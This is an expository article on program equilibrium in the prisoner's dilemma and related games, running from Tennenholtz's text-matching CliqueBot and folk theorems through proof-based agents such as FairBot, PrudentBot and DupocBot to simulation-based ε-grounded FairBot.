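### Two copies of CliqueBot

CliqueBot receives the opponent's text and runs a single test:

```
if opponent_text == my_text:
    cooperate
else:
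    defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets R = 3. If Row submits any other text, Column's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets P = 1 if the new program defects, S = 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises. Row cannot earn more than 1 by switching programs, and neither can Column, so two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium. The proof uses only R > P and P > S, so it works for every prisoner's dilemma.

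Row can't earn 5, because that would require Row's program to defect while Column's cooperates. Column's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and that copy would cooperate too. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players submit "always defect", neither can gain by switching, since the other program will defect regardless of its input.

In Tennenholtz's programming language, CliqueBot can easily refer to its own text because each program can read both players' texts as P1 and P2 and test whether they are equal. A program that receives only the opponent's text must contain something to compare that text with. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy plus the instructions for using it would be longer than the program.

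Howard solved this by storing only the instructions and using them twice. His plain-English version is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Anyone following them checks that the other text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, which is true only of a complete copy. His BASIC program compares the other program's first 18 lines with its stored lines and the next 18 with the same lines preceded by the word DATA, then checks for the closing END.

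### Tennenholtz's theorem

For games with n players, Tennenholtz starts from a target, which assigns each player a move or a random choice among moves and gives everyone at least their minimax payoff. All players submit the same text. It lists each player's part in the target and, for every player i, the moves with which the others can hold i to minimax. The copy that player j submits then works as follows:

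1. It looks up which player it is acting for.
2. It compares its own text with the other players' texts, one after another.
3. If player i's text differs, it plays j's part in the punishment of i and stops.
4. If all the texts match, it plays j's part in the target.

The copies can make different moves because each looks up a different player's entry in the same lists. If player i alone submits a different text, the other players' copies detect it and punish i, who gets at most the minimax payoff. The target gives i at least that much, so no player gains by deviating alone. The proof doesn't cover players who deviate together. If two do, the copies punish only the lower-numbered one, and both might gain.

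Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs at or above minimax, where "feasible" means that the players can produce them by choosing independently of one another. With two players, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because each player could instead submit a constant program that randomizes over moves in a way that secures this payoff whatever the opponent does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a randomization exists.

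*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the construction with an asymmetric game. A trend setter and a copier each choose style A, choose style B, or give up. The trend setter does better if their styles differ, and the copier does better if they match. The trend setter's payoff is listed first.

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
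| Trend setter: style A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter: style B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter gives up | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Giving up is strictly dominated for both players, so in the ordinary one-shot game each chooses between the two styles with equal probability. Each player's expected payoff is 2, which is also the minimax payoff.

Suppose the players submit a text with a better target, in which each gives up with probability 3/8 and otherwise tosses a coin between the styles. Both choose a style with probability 25/64, and their average payoff is then 2 each. Each player is the only one to give up with probability 15/64, and the other then gets 10. The expected payoff for each player is (25 × 2 + 15 × 10)/64 = 3.125.

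If the copier kept to this target, the trend setter could get 5 by always choosing a style. But a program that does so has a different text, so the copier's program would toss a coin between the styles, and the trend setter would get at most 2.

### The two folk theorems compared

| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs covered | Feasible payoffs above minimax | Payoffs at or above minimax that independent choices can produce |
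| Patience | δ must be high enough | Plays no role |
| Known last round | Rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Does no harm, since there is only one round |
| When the others can react to a deviation | In the next round | Before anyone moves |
| Punishment | A later decision, which the punishers may not want to carry out | Automatic |
| What players must observe | Past moves | The program that the opponent will actually run |

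Patience matters in the repeated game because a defector gains at once and loses later. In the program game, a defector never makes the initial gain, so patience does not matter.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player example, the main difficulty was making punishment credible, because punishing a deviator leaves the punisher with −2. A program can be written to play D whenever the two texts differ. If two copies each choose C with probability of about 0.87 when the texts match, both players average 0.5, and a deviator gets at most 0. A player might regret the punishment but cannot change it after submitting the program. The loss from punishing still matters when players choose what to submit, if they think someone might send the wrong text by mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff, because defection is the best reply to any move.

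With three or more players, Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't need the extra condition on payoffs that Fudenberg and Maskin imposed for repeated games. In their three-player counterexample, a program equilibrium can give all three players 0, which is below the repeated game's lower limit of 1/4.

The program theorem is therefore no better at singling out good outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players could both submit a program under which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time. Row's expected payoff is then 1.5 and Column's is 4. Row accepts this because submitting any other program would earn Row at most 1.

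Repetition helps when players need to coordinate random choices. In a long repeated game, the trend setter and the copier could average close to 5 each by taking turns giving up. In a single round with independent choices, sometimes both give up and sometimes neither does, so the highest equal payoff they can get is 3.125 each. To reach 5 each in one round, they need an added device to coordinate their choices.

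### Conditional commitments

A shop makes a conditional commitment when it advertises that it will match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops sell the same product for $500 and both make this promise. If one cuts its price to $450, the other's price falls too, so the cut wins no customers from the rival. According to Kalai and colleagues, research from 1986 showed that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

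Conditional promises can contradict each other or allow more than one outcome. If each shop promises to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises, because each price would have to be lower than the other. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match each other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the promises. In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the BASIC program) avoided this circularity with an infinite hierarchy of rules, in which each level responds to the one below.

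Kalai and colleagues found a simpler way to avoid circularity. They define a commitment device as something that selects a player's move in response to the opponent's device rather than the opponent's move. With two competing shops, each shop's device is its printed advertisement, which contains a posted price p and a rule h for responding to the rival's posted price. The shops sell at h₁(p₂) and h₂(p₁). If both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the rival's posted price, both sell at $450. CliqueBot avoids circularity in the same way, because it responds to the opponent's text without first predicting the opponent's move.

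They also require the commitments to be voluntary. Each player can make any ordinary move without a commitment, and the opponent's device can't detect which move it will be. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers always defect, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one spouse's results are as follows:

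| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates without lawyer | Other defects without lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, defects | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer does at least as well as every alternative in each column, and better than all of them against another flexible lawyer. Both spouses therefore have good reason to hire one, though neither has to.

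For their general theorem, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of voluntary devices for each finite two-player game. The equilibria with these devices produce all feasible payoffs at or above minimax, including those that require joint randomisation. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a fallback move, and a plan that assigns a probability to every outcome. If the plans match, a fixed rule adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to select an outcome. If the plans differ, both players make their fallback moves.

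In the style game, the plan could have the copier give up if the result is below 0.5 and the trend setter give up otherwise, while the other player chooses style A. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so the copier gives up. As long as one player draws a number at random, all results are equally likely whatever number the other submits, so each player's expected payoff is 5. Each player also chooses a fallback style by tossing a coin, so a player who submits a different plan gets at most 2.

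The scheme would fail if one player's device could read the other's number or fallback move and respond to it. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the set, and they leave open whether players could develop suitable devices themselves or would need an outside body to provide them. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information and adds the condition that no player gains by misrepresenting what they know.

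### Running time and behaviour

Tennenholtz had banned loops, but *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program and reduces a player's payoff the longer their program runs. If the program takes t steps, the payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is now the discount per step of computation rather than per round. A player whose program never halts gets nothing. With Fortnow's suggested δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps would reduce a payoff of 3 by only 0.000003.

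Programs in this model can run a deviator's program, find out its move and choose the most damaging reply. In the style game, this limits the deviator's payoff to 1 instead of 2, because the punisher no longer has to guess the style. Fortnow's folk theorem therefore includes payoffs below the usual minimax. It also covers jointly random outcomes, though it guarantees payoffs only to within any chosen margin of the target. Fortnow noted that Tennenholtz's programs could also produce jointly random outcomes if the players chose among programs at random.

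Other researchers tried comparing programs' behaviour instead of their text. A program could then cooperate with any program that behaves as it does, even if the two are worded differently, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, therefore restricted players to simple decision trees with conditions such as "cooperate if the other player cooperates". They call an outcome coherent if each player's move satisfies the conditions in that player's tree.

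Rewording a condition without changing its meaning makes no difference in this system, but conditions can again be circular. In their 2010 conference paper, two players who each cooperate if the other does have two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while some other pairs of strategies have none. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. The 2013 paper identifies a condition that guarantees exactly one.

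### How fragile text comparison is

If one player adds a comment to CliqueBot, the program works the same way but no longer matches the original. Two players who intended to cooperate then get 1 each instead of 3. In Tennenholtz's n-player construction, a stray space in one player's text would make all the others punish that player. Howard recognised the problem in 1988, describing a population whose members cooperate only with their own type, although the types barely differ.

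One reply is that players can agree on a text in advance. The agreement needs no outside enforcement, because each player does best by submitting the agreed text if the other does. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a property sale in which the buyer and seller must sign the same contract. They are unlikely to pick the same one from a large stack without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that agreeing on a text is harder when people write their programs independently, at different times and for more complicated tasks. Writing the two branches of CliqueBot's test in the opposite order would be enough to prevent cooperation.

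Another reply is to compare less of the text. Howard suggested checking only the subroutine that the other program uses in the prisoner's dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else. A program could also remove comments and spaces before comparing. Both changes admit more partners, but they still exclude a program that reaches the same decisions by a different method. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) points out that conditioning on the other device's identity avoids circularity but has this drawback.

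More flexible programs simulate the opponent or try to prove that it will cooperate. CliqueBot defects against these programs too, and they defect in return. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* also observed in 2022 that no other method then available could replace text comparison in Tennenholtz's theorem for general n-player games.

The definition of program equilibrium doesn't capture fragility. It depends on what a player gains by switching programs, not on how easily two players who want to cooperate can fail to do so. Oesterheld said that researchers usually treat robustness as an intuitive aim and have not made it part of a formal solution concept.

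### Whether the game is still the same

Submitting a program is a binding commitment, so players who do it are no longer playing the original one-shot game. When two people choose their moves directly, defection still strictly dominates cooperation, and a theorem about programs gives them no reason to cooperate.

Program games are meant to describe situations in which players can commit. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as possible programs, along with software. Letting players commit changes the game, but so does repetition, as Nash told Flood and Dresher. In either case, the useful question is whether the changed game describes the players' actual situation. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to manage its donations. Two charities that did this would be playing a program game almost literally, provided each ran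 the code it had published.

Kalai and colleagues weaken the objection by making commitment voluntary, so players commit because it benefits them. They still assume that a device binds the player who chooses it and that the opponent's device can respond to it. They cite a 1985 argument that handing a decision to an agent can't really change the equilibrium if the other side can't observe the arrangement. However, a 1993 paper found that even hidden delegation can have large effects on perfect equilibria.

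Howard considered another objection to calling this a real prisoner's dilemma, that two players with the same program are effectively one individual. He answered that programs can share the subroutine for this game and differ in every other respect, just as twins are separate people despite having the same genes. One can also write two programs that recognise and cooperate with each other, although neither would recognise a copy of itself. Players in a program game therefore needn't be identical to cooperate, but they do need access to each other's programs. People lack such access, although they may be able to detect each other's dispositions to some extent.

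## Theorems on programs that prove facts about each other

CliqueBot rejects every partner whose text differs from its own, however willing that partner is to cooperate. FairBot ignores the wording of the opponent's program and asks what the program will do. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it:

```
if a proof exists that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
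    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

An unconditional cooperator outputs C whatever it reads, so there is a short proof that it cooperates, and FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no correct proof can show that the defector cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the definition seems circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Most people who hear the puzzle expect defection, because neither program has an instruction to go first. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) built a wider theory on Slepnev's proof.

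### Proof systems and Löb's theorem

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic, the standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, and any text can be encoded as a number, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about what a program outputs and which proofs exist.

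For a statement φ, logicians write □φ for the statement "there is a proof of φ". A system is sound if everything provable in it is true. Since mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic is sound, one might expect it to be able to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do so only when it can already prove φ itself:

If □φ → φ is provable, then φ is provable.

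Suppose φ is "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that □φ → φ is provable and uses a self-referential statement Ψ: "If Ψ is provable, then φ."

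1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof shows that Ψ is provable, and this fact combined with Ψ yields φ. So if Ψ is provable, φ is provable.
2. By assumption, φ is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, φ is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself. Peano Arithmetic can carry out both steps, so together they are a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, step 2 gives φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

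Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues give this argument, each line of which is provable in Peano Arithmetic:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
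| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

Because line 5 is provable, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, without either having to go first. A proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists. The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, never because it has found a proof of defection.

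FairBot is never exploited if its proof system is sound. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and in a sound system that proof is correct. An opponent that defects therefore gets 1, and one that cooperates gets at most 3. Two FairBots get 3 each, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

The five lines also work for two FairBots with different text, even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. The two systems need only share a core to which Löb's theorem applies, and that core must be able to prove that both systems contain it. Barasz and colleagues point out that even systems that contradict each other can meet this condition. One FairBot could use Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other Peano Arithmetic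 plus the axiom that it is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, but the FairBot with the false axiom would no longer be safe. Against a program that cooperates only if 0 = 1 is provable in Peano Arithmetic, it would prove the false statement that its opponent cooperates, cooperate itself, and get 0.

FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how the opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. Rewriting an opponent's code doesn't change a modal agent's move if the two versions provably behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a rewritten version. An algorithm can compute in finite time how any two modal agents will play against each other, even though the agents themselves search through infinitely many proofs.

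### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against an unconditional cooperator when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot takes the extra 2 points and still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

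An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to cooperate with its own copy. Each copy must prove that the other would defect against an unconditional defector, which it would, because there is no proof in Peano Arithmetic that the defector cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, since every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, including the false statement that the defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so if PrudentBot made both checks in Peano Arithmetic, it would defect against its own copy, and against FairBot for the same reason. In PA+1 the second check succeeds, and the five-line argument for FairBot applies again.

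The table shows the payoffs when these programs meet, with the row program's payoff first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Unconditional defector | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Among these four programs, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other in every column. To do this, it has to check how the opponent plays against a third program. FairBot and the unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so its first check doesn't distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent has no such third-party test and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

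Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing FairBot's cooperation with unconditional cooperators as a virtue, since people defect against such opponents all the time without qualms. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold could go out and infect friends. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put its host in hospital, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by spreading it. If the person cared about the virus as much as about the friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

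### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot's advantage doesn't extend to all opponents. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X would get at most 1 against it, while any other program that defects against it would get 5. So no program is the best choice against every opponent.

Even among modal agents, no program does best against every opponent. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example, which Barasz and colleagues call TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. Against TrollBot, PrudentBot gets 1 and an unconditional cooperator gets 3.

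One further obstacle is JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves exactly like FairBot, so a standard based only on modal opponents can't distinguish the two. But a program that recognises FairBot's text and cooperates with nothing else would exploit JustBot. A second obstacle is a family of slow versions of FairBot, which rely on ever stronger assumptions of consistency. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the proof, that any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to reach mutual cooperation with a slow enough version.

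These results don't rule out every useful standard of optimality. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody is likely to write TrollBot except to make a point. They could not turn this into a precise criterion.

### Limits on proof length

A real computer can't run FairBot, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is the practical version, which considers only proofs of at most k characters, so its search always ends. It is less obvious that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, because a proof that each program proves that the other proves something, and so on, looks too long for any limit.

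Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that a proof does fit. The length that matters is the number of characters, not lines, since a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

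If □ₖp(k) → p(k) is provable for all k at once, then there is a threshold k̂ such that p(k) is provable for all k above k̂.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is large enough.

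"Large enough" means that the whole proof fits within the limit k. A single general proof covers every k above the threshold, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write that number, about log₂k in binary. A limit of one billion, for example, takes 30 binary digits. Since k grows much faster than its logarithm, the proof eventually fits. If the limit is too small, DupocBot defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because even the proof that this opponent cooperates is too long.

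The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses the open problem of finding an explicit value for a specific proof system and encoding. It is also unknown whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

Critch proved a similar result for programs with different source code and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must allow enough extra proof length for opponents with longer code. Two such programs cooperate with each other once both limits exceed a common threshold.

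The two programs cooperate even if they run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time, so neither printout can affect the other. Critch points out that neither program would do better by printing D, because its opponent would then find no proof that it cooperates.

The search can be slow even with a limit on proof length. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, and most proofs are much longer. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a program could check a ready-made proof of mutual cooperation first and stop almost at once. This makes the programs faster but less flexible, because a ready-made proof has to fit the details of both programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that, with a cleverer search, an ordinary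 computer could run two DupocBots that cooperate.

### When the friendlier program does worse

CupodBot cooperates by default, the reverse of DupocBot, and defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects. It therefore never exploits an opponent, but unlike DupocBot, it can be exploited. If k is ten, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. If k is a billion, or around 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CupodBot defects.

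Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, with defection in place of cooperation. If there were a short proof that both defect, both programs would defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs find it and defect.

People find these results hard to predict. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and gave them five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent predicted that the searches would fail and the programs would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the same question, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

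Some changes to DupocBot's test also preserve cooperation. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For large k, two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate. Critch and colleagues also considered a randomised version, which searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.9, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

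Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could behave in similar ways. Two companies that inspect each other's policies, and will each cooperate once sure that the other will, might need only a signed statement that they will cooperate. Critch and colleagues advise institutions about to reveal their inner workings to adopt rules like DupocBot's rather than CupodBot's. The theorems don't establish this for human organisations, whose policies are not formal texts and whose members can reconsider. Barasz and colleagues were more cautious about their own results, which they thought would not be straightforward to apply to governments and corporations.

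### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Swapping C and D in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, but this symmetry is not enough for a proof, because both programs use the same proof checker, which might treat the two letters differently. For example, if the proof system encoded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a statement about cooperation could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

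Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by specifying a proof system that treats the two moves identically. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, a symbol for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Every symbol adds the same amount to the length of a proof. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
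2. If two programs play each other and someone exchanges C and D in both, every search therefore succeeds or fails as before, and both final moves are reversed.
3. Exchanging the letters in DupocBot and CupodBot turns each program into the other. The result is the same match with the players' seats swapped, yet both seats now produce the opposite moves. This is possible only if DupocBot and CupodBot make different moves.
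4. DupocBot can't cooperate while CupodBot defects, because DupocBot is never exploited. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, not only for large values. It also means that both programs fail to prove something true. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot finds no proof of it, and DupocBot defects, but CupodBot finds no proof of that. For large k, the payoffs are:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
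|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A player choosing between these two programs does better with DupocBot whatever the opponent chooses. If both players reason this way, they get 3 each, whereas reasoning the same way about moves gets them 1 each. The proof covers only this system, and a system that treated the two moves differently would need a separate argument.

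### Other open problems and the Lean proofs

Besides the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, Duclaux and colleagues addressed three of the ten open problems in the 2022 paper. One concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when k is large. In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects needs little added to become a proof that its cooperation implies anything, including the opponent's defection. Finding such a proof makes DIMCID defect, so Löb's theorem applies whatever the opponent does. DupocBot and DIMCID therefore defect against each other, which had been an open problem.

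Another problem was whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proof length. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one but could not determine whether it cooperates with a copy of itself. Critch and colleagues had left three possible outcomes for the match between CupodBot and CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on whether each program can find a particular proof within its length limit, but did not settle which outcome occurs. The remaining six problems include finding a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem, keeping track of proof lengths in general, and designing programs for a game with three moves.

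Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without the verifications being too much longer than the proofs themselves. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version, in which the length of a verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the proof's length, but this is enough, because the argument only needs verifications of proofs that are very short compared with k. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe the programs they have in mind, but they only need to check ten, such as how to measure the length of a proof.

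### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, including each program's pairing with its own copy. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search fails.

One of the nine involves a program that cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that the opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and cooperates if it doesn't. Against DupocBot, the search fails, so the program cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that the program cooperates, but it would need a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing.

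A true statement about what a program does may have no short proof. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound proof system. The search therefore fails and the program defects. The statement "this program defects against its copy" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

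The outcomes of the nine pairings depend on a question in logic. A contradiction in the system would make every statement provable with only a few more symbols. Proving that the search by DupocBot's opponent fails therefore means proving, in effect, that the system has no contradiction of up to about k symbols. The system can prove this for any particular k by checking every possible proof, but that takes far more than k symbols. It is not known whether a proof of about k symbols exists. If there is none, DupocBot defects in this match and gets 5 while its opponent gets 0. If DupocBot finds the proof it needs, both get 3.

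The same difficulty affects the limited version of PrudentBot. The original avoids it by using PA+1 for its second check, but Duclaux and colleagues note that a program with a length limit can only raise that limit, because it has no stronger system to move to. In their version, both searches have the same limit. Two copies cooperate if each can find a proof that the other's search against an unconditional defector fails, and otherwise they defect. Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems would hold for programs with limited proof searches, given the right parameters. Critch and colleagues doubted that existing results in logic were enough to show this, and the PrudentBot result gives their doubt some support.

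### Programs too opaque to prove anything about

The theorems assume that each program can prove useful facts about the other. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that this is rarely practical. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean little to a reader, and giving one network another's numbers as input takes a lot of computation and is uninformative. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

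Rice's theorem is the weaker part of this objection. DupocBot doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It searches for a proof up to its limit and defects if it finds none, so an opponent it can't analyze gains no advantage over it. The drawback is that two programs that could have cooperated may get 1 each instead of 3. Critch and colleagues see this as useful because it gives programmers a reason to write code that is easy to verify. A proof also only needs to cover the part of the program that determines the move, which could be short and readable even if the rest is not.

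A neural network's opacity is harder to get around when the network itself chooses the move. Its designers can't simply rewrite it more clearly, and without a short proof about its output, DupocBot will defect even if the network would have cooperated. Lin and colleagues propose replacing such networks with readable source code and using language models to interpret it. This gives up the guarantee that FairBot and DupocBot get from a proof that the opponent cooperates. A language model can misread a program, and a player who cooperates because of a misreading may get 0.

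Critch and colleagues argue that some of their results may apply to systems that form beliefs without formal proofs. Such a system would need to represent numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. The researchers expect systems with general reasoning ability to have these capacities. But an agent that can reason about proofs may still be unable to find a proof about an opponent with millions of parameters.

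Levine suggests that an agent could instead use degrees of confidence. In a method called logical induction, an agent assigns prices to unproved statements, much as a market prices shares, and adjusts them as new proofs appear. The prices must not let a trader with limited computing time and limited risk make unlimited profits. An agent could price the statement "the opponent cooperates" long before anyone proves or refutes it. Levine doesn't derive a cooperation theorem from this method, and an agent that acts on a high price instead of a proof can still be exploited when the price is wrong.

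## Theorems on programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. This requires no proof, and it works even if the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The obvious program of this kind runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result:

```
return opponent(this_program)
```

A program that simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against an unconditional defector. When two copies meet, neither ever makes a move, because Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on without end, so no program in the chain has a move to copy. Two FairBots face a similar circularity, but they search for proofs instead of simulating each other, and Löb's theorem guarantees that they can find a finite proof.

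### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ended the recursion by adding a random choice. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    return opponent(this_program)
```

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. Row's program cooperates immediately one time in ten. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which also has a one in ten chance of cooperating immediately, and so on. The chain has about a 0.5% chance of going past 50 levels and zero chance of never ending. At some level, then, a program cooperates without running its opponent. The program that ran it copies the move, and so does every program above, up to Row's original one. Column's original program runs its own chain with different random numbers and gets the same result, so both players always cooperate.

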